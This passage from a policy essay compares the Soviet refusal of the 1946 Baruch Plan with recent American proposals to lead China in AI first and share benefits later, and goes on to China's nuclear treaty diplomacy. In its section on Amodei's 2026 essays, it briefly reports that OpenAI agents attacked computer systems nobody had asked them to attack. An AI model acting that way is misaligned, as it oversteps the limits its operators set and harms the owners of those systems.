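The agreement did not last once the Commission turned to its own report. On 16 December Gromyko sent Moscow the text that Baruch had submitted eleven days earlier (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Gromyko left the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time for study, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) notes that the Soviet representative took no part in discussing the draft. Poland, the only other country to abstain at the end, objected that passing a report was useless until the permanent members of the Security Council had agreed on principles.

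Gromyko returned for the final debate on 30 December. He spoke in English, which was unusual for him, and handed out copies of his remarks, perhaps following Skobeltsyn's advice to take a more active stance. He then abstained because the report did not ban the bomb.

In June 1947 the Soviet delegation, which had previously only promised to discuss international control, proposed basic rules for it. The Soviet Union still insisted that a ban on atomic weapons come first, and its position on ownership of the industry had not changed. A Soviet delegate later complained to the General Assembly, in the speech printed as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, that the United States had led the opposition to the proposal because it believed it could keep its monopoly. Gromyko told the Security Council in June 1948 that the Baruch Plan would create an international trust in which American banks and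 industrial monopolies gave the orders.

Another possible compromise was a system of quotas, which would have limited how much uranium each country mined and how much atomic energy it produced. The Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), which someone marked "approved" by hand, instructed Soviet delegates not to refuse to discuss quotas. But they were to remember that discussion did not commit the Soviet Union to accepting any. The talks could therefore have gone on for years without an agreement. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's summary, Moscow thought quotas were useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

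### The case that the terms caused the refusal

The Soviet objections described real features of the American plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that *Pravda*, in the first detailed attack in the Soviet press, focused on the plan's stages and asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace made much the same complaint from inside Truman's cabinet. Skobeltsyn observed in 1946 that any international control organisation would in reality probably be American. He was also urging his own government to take verification more seriously, so the remark is hard to attribute to a dislike of all control.

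Inspection could also have endangered the Soviet Union, because a survey of its mines and plants would have given an attacker a list of targets. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Truman's government did not adopt the idea, and the American public was tired of war. But American planners in the late 1940s knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing targets, so its secrecy did protect it.

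The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that decisions such as Truman's cancellation of lend-lease, the wartime programme of American supplies, also strengthened the Soviet tendency to act alone. Having just lost one American commitment, the Soviet government might reasonably have distrusted another that would take years to carry out and needed the approval of Congress.

None of this proves that better terms would have changed the Soviet answer, and the United States never tested the possibility by offering any. According to the Department of Energy, American officials disagreed over the veto but never considered concessions on the authority or the stages. The historian Gregg Herken, whose work Zaidi and Dafoe use heavily, explains much of this rigidity. In his account, many American policymakers regarded the bomb as a "winning weapon" that gave them diplomatic power, and Baruch's team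 supported international control only if the United States made no substantial compromise.

### The case that Stalin would have refused any terms

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so the plan's terms cannot have caused that decision. In his Wilson Center essay, Holloway interprets the documents as showing that Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that it therefore made sense to criticise the American plan while presenting a coherent alternative. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Holloway, Craig and Radchenko, and Zubok broadly agree that Stalin was determined to have the bomb and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not seem to fear the weapon's effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional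 forces.

Zubok estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, even though the country was still rebuilding its cities. Its staff used whatever American information they could find. When the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project, the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Soviet officials compared two editions and noticed that the second left out a passage on an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors. In 1946 the programme was still struggling with its first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale. Gromyko's proposed committee for exchanging information therefore looks less innocent, since Soviet scientists had much more to learn from it than to share.

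Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb does not by itself show that he would have refused every agreement. The United States also kept building bombs while it negotiated. A prudent leader in Stalin's position would have started a programme even if he hoped for a treaty, because the talks might fail and the programme would take years. Other evidence is needed to show that he would not have traded the programme away.

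Gromyko provided the best-known piece of evidence. His son Anatolii quoted him in a biography, and both the Wilson Center essay and Zaidi and Dafoe repeat the remark. Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. His opinion deserves respect because he had worked for Stalin and conducted the negotiations, but he was recalling another man's intentions some forty years later. He also said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin wanted his own bomb partly because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, a believable American commitment to disarm might in principle have affected his determination to build one.

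The Soviet diplomat Sobolev attached no such condition when he told Lindsay privately that his government wanted freedom from outside control. According to the Department of Energy, Lindsay wrote after the talk that Moscow would refuse every kind of international inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. This is the closest anyone at the time came to judging whether a specific better term would have worked. But Lindsay was guessing from one conversation, and within three weeks Stalin had approved the fifth point, which accepted a form of inspection. Lindsay was right that Moscow would not accept the American kind, but his claim about inspection in general was too broad.

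The formula for the commitment problem distinguishes the two explanations more exactly. A follower should accept only if the chance of delivery, p, exceeds (O − F) / (S − F), where S is the value of a completed deal, F is the value of accepting a deal that is not delivered, and O is the value of refusing, which here means building a Soviet bomb. If Stalin preferred the bomb to any completed deal, the required chance was above 100%. With S at 80, F at 10 and O at 90, for example, it is 114%. Raising F to 40 with gentler early stages does not help, because the required chance then rises to 125%. Only a more attractive final settlement or a less attractive Soviet programme could have made acceptance worthwhile.

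Gromyko's second sentence implies a different problem. If Stalin thought Truman would never disarm, his estimate of p was close to zero. He would have expected to end up with F, however good the completed deal would have been, and would have accepted only if F was at least as good as O. An early American sacrifice, such as destroying some bombs before the survey of Soviet ore, might then have helped by raising his estimate of p.

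The surviving cables fit the first of these readings somewhat better. Stalin and Molotov discussed how to answer American criticism and how to word their own proposals. In the cables from late 1946, they did not discuss which American concessions would make the Baruch Plan acceptable, though a government interested in a bargain probably would have. But the collection is small, and most of it dates from the last three months of 1946, when both sides had largely given up, so it cannot show what Stalin would have thought of a better offer in the autumn of 1945.

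### Why Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control in 1946 overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and would probably have happened even without one of them. They count Stalin's attitude among the causes, but they think the negotiations would have been in serious trouble with a different Soviet leader too.

One obstacle was the staged process, since any order of steps would favour one side and the two countries disagreed about how much each step was worth. Another was a trade-off between transparency and security, an idea that Zaidi and Dafoe take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans that there was no secret Soviet bomb would also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, while lighter inspections that Moscow could tolerate would have left Washington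 unsure. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both.

American support for control was also weak. Many officials were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to win it. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, Groves wrote that the industrial contest between the two countries was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Others hoped that diplomacy, conflict or even a Soviet collapse would slow the Soviet programme. Support from the more sympathetic officials depended on their view of Soviet behaviour, which was worsening with disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran. Even a signed treaty might not have lasted long in these conditions.

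Zaidi and Dafoe accept that these causes were connected. The structural problems weakened support for control and confused the policymakers, and the Americans' confidence in their monopoly made them less willing to deal with those problems. It would therefore be wrong to assume that each cause guaranteed failure on its own. If Stalin had been eager for an agreement, for instance, the Americans might have worried less about secret plants. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. Calling the failure "overdetermined" is reasonable on this evidence, but that judgement depends heavily on what historians infer about Stalin, who was secretive.

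Zaidi and Dafoe list changes that they think might have produced an agreement. All of them are large, and better drafting is not among them. They include a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, equal military power, and leaders much more concerned about the distant future. Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

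### Whether the original Acheson–Lilienthal scheme could have succeeded

Baruch's additions were easy for the Soviet delegation to criticize, and the plan might have done better without them. The consultants had left out the automatic punishments and the attack on the veto. Their strategic balance of plants would eventually have given the Soviet Union some protection against an American breach. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants believed their scheme could work, citing both Herken and the historian Barton Bernstein.

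Most of what Gromyko rejected in July was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the original version of the plan. The report centred on an international authority, which Gromyko refused as an attack on sovereignty. The report's scheme would have intruded further than Baruch's because it required the authority to own or lease uranium deposits. It also began with a survey of ore and left the date of American disarmament open. A Soviet government that feared inspectors, American majorities and a long wait for disarmament would have found all three in the original scheme.

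The consultants also relied on the goodwill of scientists working together across borders, but the American embassy in Moscow doubted that this would help much. In a State Department (1946) telegram of late April, it warned that the Soviet government had its scientists "like everything else, well in hand". If the two countries' scientists met, the embassy feared that high-minded Americans might give away more than their government wished. Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists spent far more energy making sure civilians would run the American atomic programme than analysing plans for international control.

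In December 1945, before either plan existed, Byrnes took a more flexible State Department proposal to Moscow. Drafted under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, it allowed the parties to begin one stage before finishing the previous one, which could have let American disarmament start while inspections were still under way. At that meeting the Soviet side agreed to set up the UN Commission, but agreeing to talk committed it to little, and its crash bomb programme had already been running for four months.

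The original scheme would probably have failed as well, though perhaps more slowly and with less argument about the veto. At best, it had a small chance. If Stalin refused mainly because he believed Truman would never disarm, the United States could have combined the strategic balance with an early halt to bomb production and seen whether Moscow responded. Even a refusal would have shown that the order of the stages was not the main obstacle.

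### Using the refusal as a model

If Stalin would have refused any terms, 1946 offers very little evidence about whether better terms make a rival more likely to accept. Washington offered one set of terms and barely changed it, and Stalin may not have wanted a deal at all. Anyone who uses the Soviet refusal to argue that a follower will reject a lead-then-share proposal has to show that the follower also prefers its own programme to a completed deal, while anyone who uses it to argue for fairer terms has to show that the follower does not.

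Moscow's public denunciations don't show whether it refused because of the plan's terms, since it would have called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly either way. The content of a counterproposal is more useful evidence. Gromyko's draft would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to give up almost nothing while the talks on control lasted, which is what one would expect from a government playing for time or for public opinion. China later made similar nuclear proposals while it was behind. A counterproposal that required the government making it to give up something valuable early, and to let others check, would be much better evidence that the terms were the real objection.

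## American proposals to lead in AI first and share later

Between June 2024 and May 2026, current and former employees of American AI companies published four plans for dealing with China over advanced AI. All four call for the United States and its allies to secure a lead. They differ on what China should get afterwards, and one offers it very little.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, gave the bluntest version of this proposal in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, to make its owner militarily dominant, perhaps even able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He wants an alliance of democracies to build it first, ideally about two years ahead of rivals. The United States would approach China only once it was clear that the American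 side would "decisively win". It would then guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for non-proliferation and safety rules.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described his entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Its worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage in his reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

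*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed something closer to an international organisation. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. The agreement would depend on the threat that the United States and its allies could cut a country off from advanced chips.

The most recent of the four, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones with one in which the two countries are nearly level. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten its controls on chips to bring about the first. It supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go better from a position of strength, but it does not propose to share the benefits of AI with China. *2028* belongs with the other three mainly because Anthropic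 expects the lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

Only Aschenbrenner addresses his main offer to China. Amodei's coalition would start with other countries and leave its adversaries until last. O'Keefe gives priority to members in the Global South and leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

### The terms beside Baruch's

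Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors early and disposed of the American bombs last. The AI plans are much less detailed, and readers have to infer some of their terms.

| Plan | What the follower must do first | What the leader gives up, and when | Who judges compliance | What the follower can do if the leader defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Ratify a treaty and allow a survey of its ore | Some information early, plants later, bombs last | An international authority, with majority votes on punishment | Restart its own programme, with some protection once plants are spread among countries |
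| *Situational Awareness* | Accept non-proliferation and safety rules after losing the race | Peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, once it is sure to win | Aschenbrenner names no judge | Very little |
| Entente strategy | Give up competing with the democracies | Benefits, when the follower accepts | Presumably the coalition | Compete again from further behind |
| *Chips for Peace* | Regulate its own advanced AI, if it can join | Some freedom to develop AI as it likes, from the start, and benefits for members | Inspectors, other members and, in practice, the strongest states | Leave, and probably lose access to chips |
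| *2028* | Nothing in exchange for benefits | Nothing specific | No agreement to judge | No promise to enforce |

In 1946 the Soviet Union could stop the first stage of the Baruch Plan by refusing to sign. China cannot stop the first stage of most of these plans, because it is a restriction on chips and does not require China's consent, just as the American purchases of Congolese uranium did not require Soviet consent. China would not have to reveal its laboratories or data centres before receiving anything, so it could not be tricked into an early disclosure in the way Moscow feared. But it would already be suffering the effects of the restrictions when the offer arrived.

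Amodei's demand on China goes further than Baruch's demand on the Soviet Union in one respect. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to give up atomic weapons and accept intrusive controls on its atomic industry, but he did not ask it to stop competing with the United States in general. Amodei's phrase "give up competing with democracies" has no obvious limit. If the "same bargain" includes supporting the promotion of democracy, the Chinese Communist Party would be endorsing a policy directed against governments like its own. O'Keefe's demand is much narrower, because his safety standards would cover only AI systems that could cause a global catastrophe. They would also apply to American companies.

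### What the leader would keep

The AI plans differ most from the Baruch Plan in how they end. Baruch's final stage would have left the United States with no lawful bombs and no national control of its atomic plants. None of the AI plans ends with the leader handing over its most advanced systems or the means of making them. China would receive products and services, but the United States would still decide how to make the next ones.

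O'Keefe gives the most concrete list of benefits: subsidised access to advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. He wants recipients to help choose the benefits, but warns that a country must not be able to break the agreement and keep the shared chips or models. This is sensible if the aim is to stop dangerous AI from spreading, but it is nearly the opposite of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries so that each would have some to seize if the plan collapsed. O'Keefe's recipients would have nothing to seize, and the leader could switch off their access.

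His plan includes some protection against American misconduct. Members would agree on procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful ones, and the United States could not control the chip supply alone. A Taiwanese company makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore put some pressure on Washington. If China joined, it would not have the same leverage unless it had built its own supply chain.

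Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a guarantee of non-interference, which may matter more to Beijing than cheap AI. But the promise would be hardest to believe at the point when he wants it made. He expects the United States by then to be able to overwhelm China's armed forces, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent, so nothing would force Washington to keep its word. Later American presidents would inherit the same superiority and might not feel bound by the promise.

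The offer might still work, according to the formula for the commitment problem. With the earlier illustrative figures of 80 for a completed deal (S), 10 for being let down after accepting (F) and 60 for refusing (O), the follower needs to be 71% sure that the leader will deliver. If export controls reduce O to 40, it needs to be only 43% sure. But a completed deal in which the leader keeps control of the technology may be worth only 50 to the follower, which would raise the required confidence to 75% and more than offset the effect of the export controls.

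Aschenbrenner proposes waiting until O is very low. If China has already lost, refusing the deal may be hardly better than accepting it and being cheated, so Beijing might sign without trusting Washington at all. Before then, however, a government that expects such an offer has a strong reason to prevent the American victory that the offer depends on. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that countries will be tempted to disable their rivals' data centres before anyone has pulled irreversibly ahead, and he hopes that an early enough offer would head off a "last-ditch" attack.

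Anthropic's *2028* describes the competition as a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. That may well be more realistic than Aschenbrenner's single victory, but it leaves no obvious point at which the United States would have a large enough lead to start sharing. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing.

### Amodei's later essays

Amodei's position has changed since 2024. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about dangers, including the possibility that a state or company uses powerful AI to dominate the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his main demand, that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This would limit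 the leader, which the entente passage did not do. It would protect citizens of democracies from their own governments more than it would protect China from American military pressure.

Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as presenting AI as a strategic weapon. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips among trusted partners and keep them from adversaries, and participation by every country is only a longer-term hope.

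In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). He had thought this made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though the steps did not have to come strictly in that order.

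He described the third step more specifically in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that the United States pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under the 2024 bargain, adversaries would give up competing in exchange for the benefits of AI. Under the 2026 proposal, both countries would cooperate on a danger they share, but the proposal does not offer China an end to the chip restrictions in return. China's reason to take part would have to be its own fear of losing control of AI, or of what American companies might do without an agreement.

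This is in some ways more reciprocal. Anthropic has already accepted the first step for itself, so part of the restraint would begin on the American side. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the company has also said a meaningful pause would need AI developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. But Amodei still wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and evaluators chosen by American companies would not automatically reassure Beijing.

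### Why the authors want a lead first

The main argument is that a lead gives the United States time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks the country may need to delay AI development by about six months at a critical point to make sure people can control it. It could do this with a two-year lead, but with only a two-month lead it would probably race ahead out of fear of China, and China would do the same. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

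A lead in AI helps safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Each month of delay shortens the lead, so a government that measures success by the size of its lead will be reluctant to do so. Amodei's recent essays are some evidence that at least one company would slow down, though a company's restraint does not bind its competitors or the Pentagon.

Aschenbrenner also argues against negotiating earlier. The arms-control treaties of the 1980s were stable, he writes, because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. A country gains much more by cheating when both sides have almost no weapons or the technology is changing fast. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country could break a treaty and win before the others caught up. He therefore calls the hope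 for an early safety treaty "fanciful". The same reasoning applies to the later treaty he favours, except that only the United States would then be able to benefit from breaking it.

On this view, the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 partly because the American lead was so small and short-lived that Stalin could reasonably prefer his own programme to the American offer. A much larger lead might have left him with less choice, but only if Washington had been willing to use it against him.

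All three authors who propose sharing benefits look to later nuclear history for a better precedent. President Eisenhower offered to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Under the non-proliferation regime that developed afterwards, countries received help with civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to build bombs. Aschenbrenner calls this "the only path that's been shown to work", and O'Keefe models his benefits partly on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

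That exchange was with countries that had no bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one four years before Eisenhower spoke, and it helped write the non-proliferation treaty as one of the states allowed to keep their weapons. The precedent is therefore good evidence about what Brazil or Indonesia might accept from an AI coalition, but much weaker evidence about China, whose best models are only some months behind the American ones by Anthropic's estimate. O'Keefe also notes that many people in poorer countries think the nuclear programmes delivered less than was promised.

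In a chapter called "The Project", Aschenbrenner uses a second atomic model, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, for the alliance itself. Britain and the United States agreed in it to pool their work on the bomb. The example is awkward for anyone promising to share later, because Congress cut off most of the cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Britain, a close ally, went on to build its own bomb.

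### Western objections

Boudreaux and colleagues argued in a 2025 study for RAND, an American research organisation, that a country will not regard an arrangement as fair if it locks in a rival's lead. This objection would hold even if the leading country kept its promises, so stronger guarantees would not answer it. The objection applies less to Baruch's plan than to the AI proposals, because his plan would have ended with both countries giving up the bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that a country with no better option may accept unfair terms, though it might also break them as soon as it could.

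Tegmark has a more basic objection. He thinks companies will learn to build AI as capable as people before anyone learns to control it, so whoever wins the race will lose control along with everyone else. He therefore calls it a "suicide race". He also argues that China is virtually certain to race too if the West pursues the entente strategy. He proposes instead that each country adopt safety standards for its own sake, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft, and allow only AI that people can control.

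Tegmark and Amodei disagree mostly about whether careful developers can solve the control problem in time. Unless they can, a lead is worth very little to either country. Amodei has moved closer to Tegmark's position since 2024 by calling for slower progress, but he still believes that companies can build powerful AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Tegmark's claim about China is harder to assess. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort whatever the United States does, and if he is right, American restraint alone would not prevent a race.

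Even people who want to use a lead for safety doubt that the American lead is long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. This would reverse Baruch's order, because the leader would make the first sacrifice. If the talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

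The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to doubt that a lead would bring so much leverage. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, more by spreading them through their economies than by inventing them first. If so, China could be a year behind on the best models and still do well by using good ones widely. Anthropic's *2028* accepts part of this, saying that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in models. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would soon transform those too. His whole sequence depends on this, because China would have little reason to accept terms meant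 for a defeated rival if it were only somewhat behind.

The Toda Peace Institute objects to the closed coalition because a biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, regardless of that country's alliances. This is a good argument for including China in safety arrangements early, but it does not show that the coalition should also sell China chips.

### The policy that accompanies the offers

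American policy has so far focused on gaining and keeping the lead in AI. The United States introduced sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American concern had by then shifted from the misuse of AI in general to China in particular, and that slowing China's progress became a policy goal.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended the controls to most of the world. It divided countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, a large middle group, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which already could not buy the chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule also covered the stored parameters of advanced models. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect and replace it with something simpler.

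Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more weight on selling AI abroad. Anthropic quotes the plan's aim of "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and related software. This resembles the part of the entente strategy that spreads benefits to friendly countries, except that those countries would be buying the technology. The administration has also organised a coalition to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve 'Pax Silica' Through AI* lists Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom as its first partners.

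For several years the controls had a large gap because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad. In May 2026 Anthropic cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia. Amodei asked Washington in his September essay to crack down on the practice and on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported his request and an angry Chinese reply. A new rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

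Companies have added restrictions of their own. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 the company barred firms majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models, wherever those firms were based. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore cannot buy from Anthropic today the products that a lead-then-share proposal would one day offer to China. Anthropic has security reasons for the ban, and it also competes with Chinese developers.

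The White House took one modest step toward cooperation in September 2026, when it agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. Either government could use the hotline without first conceding that the other was ahead. The larger offer of benefits in return for restraint still comes from private authors, who cannot speak for Washington, while the restrictions are already in force.

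## How China answered nuclear treaties while it was behind

China supported the first American nuclear proposal it responded to. On 19 June 1946, the day Gromyko presented his draft convention, the Chinese representative spoke in favor of Baruch's plan, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations. He represented Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which was fighting the Communists for control of the country and depended on American help.

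The Nationalists kept to this position until the talks were almost over. In June 1949 a committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted seven to two to end its discussion of the latest Soviet proposals. The Chinese delegation had drafted the resolution, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Communists founded the People's Republic less than four months later.

### Beijing as an ally of Moscow

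In December 1957 the Soviet Union proposed that it, the United States and Britain stop testing nuclear weapons for two or three years. China, which had no bomb, announced its full support within days. By October 1960 the Chinese Foreign Ministry was telling its embassies that China could not possibly agree to a Soviet plan for complete disarmament while imperialism still existed.

The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* attributes the change to the end of a trade in which China backed Soviet disarmament proposals in return for help with its bomb. Shen and Xia, in *Between aid and restriction*, trace the help to 1954, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev needed Mao's support in a domestic power struggle. A crisis over Taiwan in 1958 alarmed Moscow, and in June 1959 Khrushchev broke his promise of help. The last Soviet experts left China in 1960.

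China also had little to lose from the test halt in 1957, because it would have applied to the three countries that already had bombs, and Chinese engineers could have continued their work. China was further behind then than at any later time, so being behind did not by itself make Beijing hostile to nuclear limits.

### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which American, British and Soviet negotiators concluded on 25 July 1963, would have hurt China much more. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The three powers had already learned a great deal from testing in the open and could keep improving their weapons underground. A newcomer that signed would have to begin with underground tests, which are harder to prepare. The treaty would have prohibited China's first nuclear test, 15 months later, which took place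 on a tower, according to Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation*.

On 31 July Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", a phrase Taiwan Today quoted that September. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) later objected that the three powers were trying to consolidate their monopoly and tie other countries' hands. It added that Washington had openly said it would remain free to make, stockpile and use nuclear weapons, and to test them underground.

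This differs from the commitment problem of 1946, when Moscow had reason to doubt that the United States would ever disarm. Beijing objected to the treaty even if Washington kept its word, because under the treaty China would get nothing in return for giving up open-air tests, so better guarantees would not have helped. In this respect the Chinese complaint is closer to the Western objection that an AI agreement could lock in the leader's advantage.

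Chinese leaders made the same argument in private. The Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963) covers a meeting with Pakistan's ambassador on 12 August. Chen, also the foreign minister, said that China could not sign because the treaty was "targeted against us", and that legal underground testing would create an American and Soviet monopoly. He also feared that Washington might give nuclear weapons to India. Chen was trying to persuade Pakistan not to sign, or to sign only with conditions, so his statements are weaker evidence of what he believed than Stalin's secret cables are of what Stalin believed.

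### The basis for China's suspicion

American files show that Chen was partly right. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes a January 1963 letter in which the diplomat Averell Harriman suggested to President Kennedy that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". In April the American military chiefs completed a study of how to make China accept a test ban, with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. Curtis LeMay, one of the generals who had favoured using force to stop the Soviet bomb, signed the study. The chiefs thought joint action with the Soviet Union offered the best chance.

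Moscow did not go along. The Soviet ambassador in Washington declined to discuss the matter in May, and when Harriman raised it in Moscow in July, Khrushchev would not admit to being worried, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). But Harriman cabled on 18 July that Khrushchev would try to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to sign the treaty (State Department's *Editorial Note*).

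In August the State Department publicly rejected China's charge of collusion, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported. The denial was narrowly accurate, because Washington and Moscow had no joint plan against the Chinese bomb. But Washington had tried to arrange one, so Beijing's suspicion was more than propaganda.

### The Chinese counterproposal

Along with its attack on the treaty, Beijing proposed that every country promise to destroy its nuclear weapons "completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely". Premier Zhou Enlai sent the text to the world's heads of government on 2 August, and Peking Review (1963), an official magazine for foreign readers, printed it. Countries would also destroy the missiles and aircraft that carried the weapons and close the institutions that researched, tested and made them. A world summit would discuss this goal and four first steps:

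- closing all foreign military bases and bringing home all nuclear weapons kept abroad;
- setting up nuclear-weapon-free zones, including one that covered the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- ending all trade in nuclear weapons and in the technical data for making them;
- stopping all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

Zhou's text resembled Gromyko's 1946 draft. Both answered a limited or gradual plan with a total ban, which would have required the most from countries that already had bombs. Zhou's text went further by also covering delivery systems and laboratories. Gromyko's draft set a deadline, but Zhou's text did not, and it never mentioned inspection.

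China would have given up something under its own plan. A ban on all tests would have stopped the Chinese bomb program just before its first test, and the Asian zone would have included Chinese territory. By that measure, the offer was more serious than Gromyko's. It was also safe to make, because nothing would happen until the leaders of every country had met, and neither Washington nor Moscow was going to give up its foreign bases at Beijing's request.

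Sinha (1964), an Indian official, argued in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* that the proposal was a cover for China's weapons programme, meant to defeat the test ban and prepare a popular excuse for a Chinese bomb. India had lost a border war to China little more than a year earlier, so Sinha was hardly neutral, but he had good evidence. In October 1963 Chen Yi told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were the mark of a first-class power and that China needed tests for its prestige. NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China* quoted Chen from the same visit as saying that China must have modern weapons "even if China has to go without trousers". A government that wanted the bomb for prestige would still have wanted it after other countries agreed to stop testing.

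### After the first Chinese test

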